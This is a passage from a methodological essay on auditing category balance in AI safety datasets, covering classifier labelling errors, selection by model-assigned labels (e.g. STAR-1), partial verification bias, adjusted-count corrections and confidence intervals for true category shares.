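As long as b is below 1/K, this moves every share towards 1/K, the share in a perfectly balanced dataset. With four categories and b = 0.04, a share of 60% becomes 54.4% and a share of 1% becomes 4.84%. Fraud loses a small fraction of its prompts, but that number is large compared with the sizes of the categories that receive them. The first invented classifier behaves roughly like this.

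A classifier concentrates the distribution when errors from many categories go to one label that is already large. The distribution can stay the same if errors instead land on each label in proportion to that category's true share. For example, if a tenth of the items in every category got a new label drawn at random in those proportions, the expected counts would not change.

Whether a given confusion matrix makes a dataset look more balanced also depends on the dataset. With 2,500 true prompts in each category, the first classifier would report 2,950 fraud, 2,600 hate, 2,400 self-harm and 2,050 weapons prompts, so the largest count would be 1.44 times the smallest. An auditor could not tell from these counts alone that the builders' claim of balance was correct.

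### Real labels err in both directions

Incorrect labels inflated the apparent diversity of wildlife in a set of 33,403 camera-trap records from Kenya. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, used these records to test a method for choosing which labels experts should check. The submitted labels, in 50 broad categories, gave a Hill-Shannon diversity of 8.16. After experts corrected the labels, it was 4.94, so the original figure was 65% too high.

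The error can affect payments to landowners, because biodiversity credit schemes base them on scores of this kind. Lin and colleagues point out that labelling a cow as a lion could add a rare species to the list, while confusing two common and closely related species might barely affect the score. They do not attribute the submitted labels to a classifier, so the case shows how label errors can affect a diversity score, not how a particular model behaves.

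Language models can err in opposite directions on the same items. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had people and four models label 500 Bengali social media comments. Each comment got one of eight topic categories, including "Other", and a yes-or-no label for hate. The effective numbers in this table follow from the published topic counts:

| Labeller | Comments in "Other" | Effective number of topics | Comments labelled hateful |
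|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 291 | 3.9 | 46 |
| Claude | 169 | 4.7 | 26 |
| Gemini | 390 | 2.4 | 11 |
| ChatGPT | 427 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Grok | 441 | 1.7 | 10 |

The human annotators and the four models had the same instructions to choose "Other" when the topic was unclear and "No" when hate was uncertain. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok used "Other" far more than the humans did, which made the topics look more concentrated. Claude used "Other" less and put 191 comments under national news, compared with the humans' 96, so its topics looked more evenly spread. All four models labeled fewer comments as hateful than the humans did.

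Pramanik and colleagues attribute this tendency to the fallback options. Their comparison does not test that explanation directly, because they did not repeat the task without those options. Claude's topic labels also show that a fallback option does not affect every model in the same way.

A classifier can also overuse a label that isn't a fallback. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models that process images and text could identify the main hazard in 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the rickshaw category for 426 images (85.2%), although annotators had put only 205 (41.0%) in it. The researchers suggest that the model often focused on a conspicuous vehicle when the main danger was something else, such as a pedestrian or a damaged road.

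The model's labels left only 74 images for the other 11 categories. No matter how the model divided them, the effective number of categories in its labels could not exceed 2.2. The annotators' labels give at least 2.6, based only on the 205 rickshaw images and the 55 with no major hazard. The true gap is probably larger, since this minimum assumes all the remaining images belong to one category.

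The test is limited evidence about labelling in general. The three models are small, and the researchers chose the photographs for variety rather than to represent typical roads. One annotator labelled each image and two reviewers checked the results, but the study has no measure of agreement between independent annotators.

In the same study, a measure of balance was nearly right even though almost all the labels were wrong. The annotators judged the risk to be latent in 404 images, immediate in 41, absent in 55, and both immediate and latent in none. MiniCPM-V-4.6 labelled 283 images as "both" and 217 as immediate, and only eight of its 500 labels were correct. The effective number of categories was still similar, at 1.98 for the model and 1.86 for the annotators.

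## What changes when the classifier also selected the data?

Many dataset builders use a classifier's labels both to describe items and to choose which to keep. They cap the largest categories, take a fixed number from each, or discard everything with a certain label. *DT-Guard* (2026), for example, cut a training set from 1,121,574 samples to 811,897, partly by sampling across nine risk types to keep the most common ones from dominating. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tests refusals on a "category-balanced core" of 140 prompts, ten for each of the 14 hazard categories in Llama Guard 3's taxonomy.

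When a builder selects equal numbers of prompts per model-assigned label, the equal counts are not evidence that the true categories are balanced. Suppose the builder selects 400 prompts with each of the four labels from the invented dataset of 10,000. If the classifier had assigned those labels at random, the builder could still select 400 of each, but the 1,600 prompts would have roughly the original mix of 960 fraud, 480 hate, 144 self-harm and 16 weapons.

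### How STAR-1 went from 41,000 instructions to 1,000

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 1,000 harmful instructions with reasoned answers for the safety training of reasoning models. The researchers began with 529,816 instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o then assigned each one to one or more of eight categories, such as self-harm or privacy, or to "Other", which the researchers left out. DeepSeek-R1 was given the safety policy for each remaining instruction's category and answered the instruction. GPT-4o scored the reasoning and answers on three criteria, and the researchers kept only the 2,368 samples with full marks on all three.

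The last cut, from 2,368 to 1,000, was meant to preserve diversity. It used the category labels and the data sources to give each sample a discard score:

discard score = (share of samples from the same source) × (share of samples in the same category)

Each sample's score is its source's share of the samples multiplied by its category's share, or zero if either share is below average. The procedure removes the sample with the highest score and repeats until 1,000 remain. If one source supplied 40% of the samples and one category made up 30%, a sample from both would score 0.12. The procedure would remove it before a sample from the same source in a category with a 20% share, which would score 0.08. A sample in a category with a below-average share scores zero, however common its source.

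This rule uses GPT-4o's label as the category, so a labelling error can determine whether a sample is kept. The paper's example of the labelling step is a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details, which GPT-4o put under privacy. The request also fits illicit behaviour, a category whose definition includes fraud. If illicit behaviour had an above-average share and privacy a below-average one, the privacy label would protect the request from removal.

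Wang and colleagues describe the final set as much more balanced than the original 41,000, though not uniform, because some categories had few samples with top scores. Both distributions are counts of GPT-4o's labels. The paper includes the classification prompt and category definitions, but reports no human check or accuracy figure for the labels. Five models trained on the dataset improved by an average of 40% on safety benchmarks. This is good evidence that the data is useful, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because a model can learn to refuse a request even if its category label is wrong.

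*SafeRBench*, which is also balanced by label, reports a human comparison. Annotators agreed with GPT-4o on the category of 84.57% of the queries they checked. However, GPT-3.5 assigned the dataset's preliminary categories, so the figure describes a different model. If the same agreement rate held for GPT-3.5's labels in every category, annotators would dispute the labels of about 29 of the 188 queries in each, though some of these errors could cancel out in the category counts.

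### The true make-up of a balanced set

An auditor can work out the true make-up of a selected set from the mix of true categories behind each label. If the builder kept kⱼ items with label j, then on average:

true count of category i = Σⱼ kⱼ × (fraction of items labelled j that truly belong to i)

When i and j are the same category, the fraction is the label's precision. In the invented dataset, 70 of the 445 prompts labelled weapons are about weapons, so 400 of them would include about 400 × 70/445 = 63 real ones. The same calculation for every label gives this table, in which rounding affects some totals:

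| Label | Kept | Truly fraud | Truly hate | Truly self-harm | Truly weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 384 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Hate | 400 | 33 | 354 | 12 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 400 | 82 | 71 | 245 | 2 |
| Weapons | 400 | 216 | 81 | 40 | 63 |
| Total | 1,600 | 715 | 517 | 301 | 67 |

The selection made the dataset more balanced. In the original 10,000 prompts, the largest category was 60 times the size of the smallest, and now it is about 11 times the size. The effective number of categories rose from 2.54 to 3.23, although it would be exactly 4 if calculated from the labels. But more than half of the prompts labelled weapons are about fraud. The original pool had only 100 real weapons prompts, so no selection method could have found 400.

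The calculation assumes that the builder chose at random among the prompts with each label. A quality filter breaks this assumption if it favours some true categories over others. If weapons prompts were twice as likely as others with the same label to pass the filter, the label's precision would rise from 16% to 27%.

STAR-1's scoring step could have had this kind of effect. An instruction with the wrong category led to an answer based on the wrong policy, which may have scored lower for relevance. But GPT-4o was given the same policy when it scored the answer, so it may have failed to detect its own labelling mistake. Precision measured on the 41,000 instructions could therefore be wrong for the final 1,000, and an auditor should measure it on the final set.

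### Why the kept items do not reveal sensitivity

The usual correction for classifier errors adjusts the labelled share for sensitivity and specificity. It assumes that the labelled share came from the classifier's behaviour on the items, but in the balanced set the builder set the labelled share of weapons at 25%. With the original sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 96.2%, the correction would put the true share at 32%, or 513 weapons prompts. That is further from the true count of 67 than the uncorrected count of 400.

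Measuring the error rates again on the 1,600 prompts would not solve the problem. The builder kept 90% of the prompts labelled weapons but only 7% of those labelled fraud, so most of the weapons prompts that the classifier had mistaken for fraud are gone. The classifier now appears to catch almost all weapons prompts:

| True category | Sensitivity in all 10,000 | Apparent sensitivity in the 1,600 |
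|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 88% | 54% |
| Hate | 85% | 68% |
| Self-harm | 80% | 81% |
| Weapons | 70% | 94% |

These apparent rates describe the 1,600 prompts, but they reflect the builder's quotas as well as the classifier. An auditor who used them to estimate how many weapons prompts the classifier missed in the original pool would get a number that is far too low.

If a builder keeps only the prompts with one label, the dataset contains no information about how many prompts the classifier missed. Suppose someone makes a weapons dataset from the 445 prompts with that label. An auditor could read all 445 and find that 70 are about weapons. But the 445 would be the same whether the classifier had missed 30 weapons prompts or 3,000, because the dataset leaves out every prompt it missed.

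### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when mainly the patients who test positive get the definitive test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) calls this partial verification bias. Sometimes the definitive test is impossible for the other patients. For example, when a scan for spreading cancer finds nothing, a surgeon has no spot to biopsy.

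*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them also had angiography, an invasive examination of the arteries that served as the standard for diagnosing coronary artery disease.

| Scan result | Patients | Had angiography | Of these, had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
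| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among the patients who had angiography, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 97.5%. Its specificity was only 14%. Both figures are misleading because doctors performed angiography on 30% of the patients with positive scans and 3% of those with negative ones.

Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. It assumes that the unexamined patients had the disease as often as the examined patients with the same scan result. If N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of patients with positive and negative results, and p₊ and p₋ are the fractions with the disease among those examined, then:

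sensitivity = (N₊ × p₊) ÷ (N₊ × p₊ + N₋ × p₋)

Here N₊ × p₊ is 1,423 × 195/427, or about 650 cases, and N₋ × p₋ is 1,265 × 5/44, or about 144. The corrected sensitivity is 650/794, or 82%, and the same method raises the specificity to 59%. The estimated share of patients with the disease falls from 42% among those examined to 30% overall.

The correction requires that, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to examine someone did not depend on whether that person had the disease. Doctors may well have examined the patients with negative scans who worried them most, in which case p₋ is too high. De Groot and colleagues point out that this assumption cannot be tested with the available data. When Arifin and Yusof used a different model that allowed the disease itself to affect the decision, the estimated sensitivity fell to 71%.

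In a dataset audit, a human reading the item is the equivalent of angiography. Suppose the auditor has the 1,600 selected prompts and the builder has published the label counts for the original 10,000. The auditor can read the 400 prompts with each label and scale the results up to the published counts. On average, this gives estimates of 70 weapons prompts under the weapons label, 20 under fraud, and 5 each under hate and self-harm. The estimated sensitivity is then 70/100, which is correct. This method works only if the builder chose prompts at random within each label. It fails if the builder discarded a whole label, as Wang and colleagues did with "Other", because p is then unknown for that label.

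Even when the assumption holds, the corrected estimate can depend heavily on a handful of items. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients in which doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 have the disease, 87% if one does, and 100% if none does. They also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

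The invented dataset has the same weakness. The auditor would expect to find only one or two weapons prompts among the 400 prompts labelled fraud, and each one represents about 14 in the original pool. If the other results match their averages, finding none would give an estimated sensitivity of 88%, and finding three would give 58%. Both outcomes are quite likely by chance.

### What a filter leaves behind

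Developers also filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The coverage claim is then that a category is absent or nearly absent, and the most important errors are documents in that category that the filter missed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text that could give a model knowledge related to biological threats. It flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178. About 92% of the pretraining documents, some 375 million, were not flagged and had no further review.

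The blocklist flagged 98.02% of 9,782 relevant documents, which were scientific papers and versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. To make the test more like the web, the researchers added 1,027 web pages that a Llama model had judged relevant, and the figure rose to 98.21%. But the Llama model had reviewed only pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of the additions. Counting all 1,027 as successes produces exactly this rise. The test is therefore good evidence about scientific writing but almost none about relevant web pages with fewer than two blocklist terms.

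There is separate evidence that the filter removed useful material. On biology questions that are hard to guess from the answer options alone, a model trained on the strongly filtered data scored 35%, compared with 43% for a model trained on unfiltered data and 25% for random guessing. These scores don't measure how many relevant documents remain. If one in 10,000 of the unflagged documents were relevant, about 37,500 relevant documents would remain, but a random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents would probably contain none.

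The rejected documents matter too, because a filter can remove subjects that nobody meant to remove. *DETER* (2026) describes a filter that its developers set to remove nearly all medical documents. On test data it removes 99% of them with a precision of 0.45, so more than half of what it removes is not medical. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 would leave 15% of the medical documents in the training data. An auditor who sees only the kept documents could estimate how much medical text remains, but not which other subjects the filter partly removed.

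An evaluation set that lacks safe text has the opposite gap. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, adjusted the thresholds of a Polish safety classifier on a benchmark in which 97% of the prompts involved crime and almost none were safe. The classifier then flagged crime in every safe text, but the benchmark had too little safe text to reveal this. They had to refit the thresholds on data that included safe text, after which the classifier caught fewer of the adversarial crime prompts.

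An auditor of a filtered dataset therefore needs random samples of the items the builder kept, the items that were rejected, and the items no classifier reviewed. For STAR-1, the samples would include instructions labelled "Other" and some of the tens of thousands that scored below full marks. If the builder has deleted the items it left out, the auditor can still measure the precision of the published labels but cannot estimate what the selection missed.

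An audit should check every group of items by the same method. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of the others had a follow-up telephone call. Treating the call as equivalent to the X-ray made a negative result look more reliable than it was. An audit would risk the same bias if people read the flagged items and a language model checked the rest.

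### Scores on a mislabelled category

Selection by label also affects the results that people get from a benchmark. A model's score on a labelled category is an average of its scores on the true categories behind that label:

score on label j = Σᵢ (fraction of items labelled j that truly belong to i) × (score on those items)

Suppose a model refuses 98% of fraud prompts, 95% of hate prompts, 90% of self-harm prompts and only 40% of weapons prompts. On the prompts labelled weapons in the invented dataset, its expected refusal rate is:

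(240 × .98 + 90 × .95 + 45 × .90 + 70 × .40) ÷ 445 = 87%

A developer would see a refusal rate of 87% for weapons when the true rate is 40%. If the model refused no weapons prompts, the measured rate would still be 81%, and if it refused all of them, the measured rate would be 97%. The calculation treats mislabelled prompts as typical of their true category, which may be wrong. For example, a fraud prompt that the classifier mistook for a weapons prompt may mention guns, and a model may refuse it more often than other fraud prompts.

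## Can known error rates recover the true shares?

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can solve the forward equation for the true shares. For one category against all the others, the equation is:

labelled share = sensitivity × s + false positive rate × (1 − s)

Solving for the true share s gives:

s = (labelled share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The numerator subtracts the labels that would appear even if the category were empty. The denominator is the amount by which the labelled share would rise if the true share went from 0% to 100%. In the invented dataset, the labelled share of weapons is 4.45%, the false positive rate is 3.79% (375 of 9,900) and the sensitivity is 70%:

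(4.45 − 3.79) ÷ (70 − 3.79) = 0.66 ÷ 66.21 = 1.0%

This is the true share, 100 prompts in 10,000.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and quantification researchers call it the adjusted count. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, trace it at least to Gart and Buck in 1966, twelve years before Rogan and Gladen's paper. Vucetic and Obradovic first described it as a quantification method in 2001, and Forman, who gave quantification its name, took it up in 2005. According to *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023), practitioners often use uncorrected counts, usually because they don't know that better methods exist.

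### Correcting every category at once

Applying the formula to each category in turn can give wrong counts, because the false positive rate for weapons depends on the mix of the other three categories. Suppose an auditor measures this rate on a calibration set, a set of items with both model-assigned and reference labels. If the set has equal numbers of fraud, hate and self-harm prompts, the rate is 4.0% instead of 3.79%, and the formula gives 68 weapons prompts instead of 100.

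Using the whole confusion matrix avoids this problem. Writing out the forward equation for each label gives four equations with four unknowns:

5,495 = .88 × fraud + .05 × hate + .05 × self-harm + .20 × weapons

2,885 = .04 × fraud + .85 × hate + .10 × self-harm + .05 × weapons

1,175 = .04 × fraud + .07 × hate + .80 × self-harm + .05 × weapons

445 = .04 × fraud + .03 × hate + .05 × self-harm + .70 × weapons

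The only solution is 6,000, 3,000, 900 and 100. In matrix terms, the auditor multiplies the labelled counts by the inverse of the confusion matrix. For weapons, this works out as:

1.4547 × 445 − 0.06053 × 5,495 − 0.04103 × 2,885 − 0.08200 × 1,175

= 647 − 333 − 118 − 96 = 100

The first term scales up the weapons labels to account for members the classifier missed, and the others subtract the expected false positives. This leaves a small difference between much larger numbers, so a modest error in any of them can change the result a lot.

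Lee and colleagues tried the matrix version on simulated review scores, with 1,000 items in six categories and a calibration set of 200. Averaged over ten runs, the uncorrected counts were off by a total of 167 items across the categories, and the corrected counts by 50. Single runs were less reliable. The published standard errors imply that the estimate for "strong reject", which had 50 true members, typically varied by about 12 from run to run.

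Machine learning researchers also call this calculation black box shift estimation. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces it with a hypothetical hospital whose pneumonia detector was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. Months later the detector flags 5% of patients, and the hospital wants to know the real rate without diagnosing everyone again. The method solves the same equations for the ratio of each category's new share to its old one. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) treats black box shift estimation and the adjusted count as the same method. Lipton and colleagues learned of the earlier versions only after submitting their paper.

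Their main addition was a set of theoretical guarantees, including a proof that the estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge on the true shares as the calibration set and the new dataset grow. The proof requires that items within each category are alike across the two datasets, that every category in the new dataset also appears in the calibration set, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as these conditions hold.

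Consistency only describes what happens in very large samples. For finite samples, Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error proportional to 1/σ², where σ measures how well the classifier separates the categories. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is no larger than the smallest category's share of the calibration set, so 1/σ² is at least 16 with four equal categories and at least 10,000 if the smallest category has a share of 1%. The actual error can be far below this bound, but the guarantee is weak for rare categories.

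### What 500 hand labels can tell an auditor about weapons

In a real audit, the error rates are estimates. The variance of the corrected share therefore has three parts:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + s² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the labelled share among n items, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-members and members in the calibration set. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample behaviour assuming that the calibration set and the dataset are independent samples.

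Suppose an auditor's calibration set has 500 prompts that are not about weapons and 50 that are. The standard error for the weapons share then breaks down as follows:

| Source of error | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts that happened to get the label | 0.31 |
| Specificity, from 500 non-members | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity, from 50 members | 0.10 |
| All three combined | 1.32 |

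The combined error is larger than the 1% share itself. Almost all of it comes from the specificity, because a small error in the false positive rate applies to 9,900 prompts. Reducing that part to 0.2 points would take about 20,000 non-members, twice as many as the dataset contains. Even then, the combined error would be nearly 0.4 points, and reading all 10,000 prompts would have been less work.

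The auditor would expect 19 false positives among the 500 non-members, but could easily find 15 or 23 by chance. If the sensitivity estimate is exactly right, the corrected count depends on that number as follows:

| False positives among 500 | Estimated weapons prompts |
|---|---|
| 15 | 216 |
| 19 | 98 |
| 23 | −23 |

Each extra false positive lowers the estimate by about 30 prompts. With 15 false positives, the dataset would appear to meet a minimum of 200 prompts per category, but with 23, the estimate is impossible.

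An example from Edwards and colleagues has the same weakness. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 97%. Correcting for these error rates gives a share of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. With no false positives, the corrected share would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1.0%.

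A classifier that rarely gives false positives can be much better for this purpose, even if it is less accurate overall. The second invented classifier, which defaults to fraud, labels 60 prompts as weapons, all correctly, and misses the other 40. Dividing 60 by its sensitivity of 60% gives the true count of 100. If the auditor knew that its false positive rate was zero and measured its sensitivity on 50 members, the standard error would be only about 0.17 points. But if the auditor only knew that it gave no false positives among 500 non-members, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, enough to produce all 60 labels.

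Correction can also make estimates worse when the classifier's bias is already small. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often a language model preferred their answers, then compared the order with one based on human votes. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected scores matched the human order in 86% of 100 random splits of the data. Correction based on a tenth of the data reduced that to 46%, because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. When they used 40% of the data for calibration, the corrected scores matched in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the uncorrected scores.

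A comparison of corrected shares from two datasets includes the errors of both corrections. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected an automatic scorer's results separately in two experimental conditions, which reduced the estimated difference between the conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. The study's main rater, another language model, had found a difference of 7.0, so the corrected estimate was only slightly closer to the rater's figure than the uncorrected one. The corrected estimate's interval also included zero.

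### Estimates below zero

The corrected share is negative whenever the labelled share is below the estimated false positive rate, and it exceeds 100% whenever the labelled share is above the estimated sensitivity. In the weapons example with 500 non-members, about one audit in five would give a negative estimate.

Many analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and set the estimate to zero whenever the labelled share was below 3.2%, the estimated false positive rate. That rate was based on three errors in 94 calibration pairs. One more error would have raised it to 4.3%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 2.1%.

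Truncating at zero avoids impossible negative shares, but it makes the estimates too high on average because it raises those below zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Over many audits like the weapons example, the truncated estimates would average about 1.2% instead of 1.0%. If the weapons category were empty, they would average about 0.5%, or 50 prompts. An auditor who plans to combine results from several datasets should therefore keep the negative values.

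A negative estimate may also mean that the error rates are wrong for this dataset. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) advise that it may be better not to correct until the test's accuracy is clearer. The standard error helps distinguish the two explanations. An estimate of −0.2% with a standard error of 1.4 points is unremarkable, but −8% with the same standard error would be strong evidence that the classifier behaves differently on this dataset.

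The correction cannot recover a category's true share if the classifier never assigns that label. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked transactions for defects flagged none in one batch. When the flagged share is zero, the formula can only give zero or a negative number, however many defects the model missed. For batches with some flags, the paper estimates that a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of 29% to 56%, but describes this as illustrative. The sensitivity of about 20% is measured over patterns of defects, while the flagged share is measured over turns in a conversation. An auditor of a conversation dataset could make the same mistake by measuring error rates on whole conversations and then using them to correct a count of messages.

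### When the classifier confuses two categories

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity minus false positive rate, is called Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. If members and non-members get the label at the same rate, J is zero and the labelled share contains no information about the true share.

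With more than two categories, the same problem occurs when the classifier labels two of them in almost the same way. Suppose it gave the hate label to 52% of hate prompts and 48% of self-harm prompts, and the self-harm label to the rest. Among the 3,000 hate prompts and 900 self-harm prompts, it would use the hate label 1,992 times on average, and from that count the correction would recover the right split. But it could easily use the label 39 more times by chance, and the correction would then estimate 3,975 hate prompts and −75 self-harm prompts.

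If the classifier assigned labels at the same rates to items from both categories, the matrix would have no inverse, and every split of their combined share would fit the labels equally well. The combined share would still be reliable, because the classifier in this example rarely confuses either category with any other. The two overlapping drug subcategories in *SafeAtlas-VL* may have this problem.

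One common remedy is constrained fitting. Instead of inverting the matrix, the auditor searches for shares that are all at least zero, add up to 100%, and come as close as possible to reproducing the labelled shares. The usual measure of closeness is the sum of squared differences:

Σⱼ (labelled share of j − Σᵢ sᵢ × mᵢⱼ)²

*Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016) shows that this kind of constrained regression covers the major quantification methods, and gives versions with other measures of distance. Damke and Hüllermeier use the squared version and cite evidence that it is a sensible default. Alternatives include clipping the impossible values and rescaling the rest, or using a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the ordinary inverse does not.

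Constrained fitting always gives a possible answer but adds no information about categories that the classifier cannot separate. In the example with 39 extra hate labels, it would give 3,900 hate prompts and no self-harm prompts. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the self-harm category was empty.

Regularisation adds a penalty for solutions that seem implausible in advance. For severity levels, which have a natural order, the penalty might discourage sharp jumps in share between neighbouring levels. Harm categories have no such order, so the auditor would need a different assumption, such as that the shares are roughly equal or close to those in the calibration set. A penalty that favours equal shares would be a poor way to check a builder's claim of balance, because it pushes the result towards that claim.

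Merging the confused categories is more transparent. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories, or limiting which confusions the matrix allows, when there are too few calibration items to estimate every cell. However, the audit can then support claims only about the merged category. For example, it could confirm that the dataset contains about 3,900 prompts about hate or self-harm, but not that at least 200 are about self-harm.

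### Intervals for the corrected share

A confidence interval for the corrected share has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Some older methods treat sensitivity and specificity as known and include only the chance variation in the labelled share. That approach gives an interval of about 0.4% to 1.6% for weapons, where the error rates are estimated from 19 false positives among 500 non-members and 35 correct labels among 50 members. In repeated audits, such intervals would contain the true share only about a third of the time.

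Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. It starts by moving each estimated proportion slightly towards one half:

Sp′ = (correctly labelled non-members + 1) ÷ (m₀ + 2)

Se′ = (correctly labelled members + 1) ÷ (m₁ + 2)

p′ = (items with the label + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

Putting these values into the correction formula gives an adjusted share, s′. The 95% interval is then:

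s′ + d ± 1.96 × standard error

d = 7.68 × [s′ × Se′(1 − Se′)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − s′) × Sp′(1 − Sp′)/(m₀ + 2)]

The standard error comes from the variance formula, using the adjusted values and sample sizes. The term d shifts the centre slightly, and limits below 0% or above 100% are cut off. The added counts matter most when the calibration set contains no errors of one kind. If none of the 500 non-members got the weapons label, a method that took the specificity as exactly 100% would rule out false positives. The adjusted specificity is 99.8%, so the interval still allows for a few false positives.

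For the weapons example, s′ is 0.74% and the interval runs from 0% to 3.4%. An auditor could conclude that the published count of 445 is too high, because 4.45% lies outside the interval. But the true count could be anywhere from zero to about 340, so the auditor couldn't determine whether the dataset has at least 200 weapons prompts.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 items, 200 calibration labels and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true shares from 0% to 100%. The interval contained the true share close to 95% of the time at every share tested. An interval around the uncorrected share almost never did, except at a few shares where the bias was small. On real human votes about six chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the random splits, but they were 18 to 27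 percentage points wide.

Flor and colleagues compared frequentist and Bayesian intervals more broadly, using about a million simulated datasets. They drew the true share at random from 0% to 100%, the sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 100%, and the size of each validation study from 50 to 5,000. Four traditional intervals contained the true share much less often than the intended 95%. One of these was the interval from Rogan and Gladen's paper, which allows for uncertainty in the error rates but relies on a poor approximation. The Lang-Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian interval both contained the true share about as often as intended, and the Bayesian one was slightly narrower.

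The Bayesian method assigns probability distributions to the true share, sensitivity and specificity, then updates them with the data. The distribution for the share covers only 0% to 100%, so the estimate always stays within those limits. In the simulation, about 4% of the Rogan-Gladen estimates fell outside them before any correction for range, and in those cases the Bayesian estimates were better.

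This advantage may not carry over to rare harm categories. Flor and colleagues assumed in advance that every share from 0% to 100% was equally likely. They generated the true shares the same way, so only about one simulated setting in a hundred would have had a true share below 1%. In the weapons example, the same assumption gives a Bayesian estimate of about 1.4%, or 140 prompts, because the true share could be more than one percentage point above 1% but not more than one point below it. An auditor with good reason to expect a rare category can start from a distribution that favours small shares, but should publish that choice, since it affects the result.

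With several categories, the auditor needs an interval for each share, and sometimes a joint region that contains them all. Moreo and colleagues tested a Bayesian version of the matrix correction on 42 datasets of text, images and tables. Before any further tuning, its joint regions missed the 95% coverage target by an average of 13 points, the best result of the six methods they compared. Regions made by resampling the uncorrected counts missed it by 60 points. But the matrix correction had the widest regions, and it estimated the shares less accurately than methods that use the classifier's scores as well as its labels.

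Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct joint regions for the true shares without inverting the confusion matrix. They put a confidence interval around each cell of the matrix and each labelled share. With four categories, there are 20 intervals, made wide enough that all of them contain their true values at once with the required probability. A set of true shares belongs to the region if it is consistent with some matrix and some labelled shares within those intervals. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the lowest and highest possible share for each category.

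The guarantee holds for samples of any size, and the intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method that carried intervals through matrix inversion. In simulations with 200 or more categories, the earlier method's intervals were typically more than a thousand times as wide. Li and colleagues estimate the ratio of each category's share in the new dataset to its share in the calibration data, so an auditor has to convert these ratios into shares.

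The new method cannot make up for missing data. If the calibration set contains no weapons prompts, the lower limit for every cell in that part of the matrix is zero, and the constraints place no upper limit on the weapons share. The regions are also larger than they need to be, because the method doesn't require the shares to add up to 100%.

### Dividing the hand labels, or doing without the classifier

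An auditor with a fixed budget of hand labels has to decide how many to spend on members of the category and how many on non-members. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for classifiers with high sensitivity and specificity:

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − Se)]

A small pilot sample, such as 10 items of each kind, provides the first estimates of Se and Sp. For weapons, the rule gives 7.6 non-members for each member, while the variance formula gives a best ratio of 41 to 1. The ratios differ because the rule uses the labelled share of 4.45% instead of the true share of 1%, and because a sensitivity of 70% is not high.

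In practice, the rule does almost as well as the best ratio. With 550 hand labels, the part of the standard error that comes from calibration would be 1.72 points for an equal split, 1.30 for the rule and 1.25 for the best ratio. The best ratio would also leave only 13 members for measuring sensitivity, too few to notice a problem with it. Either division requires the auditor to find enough weapons prompts first, but a random sample of 550 would contain only five or six.

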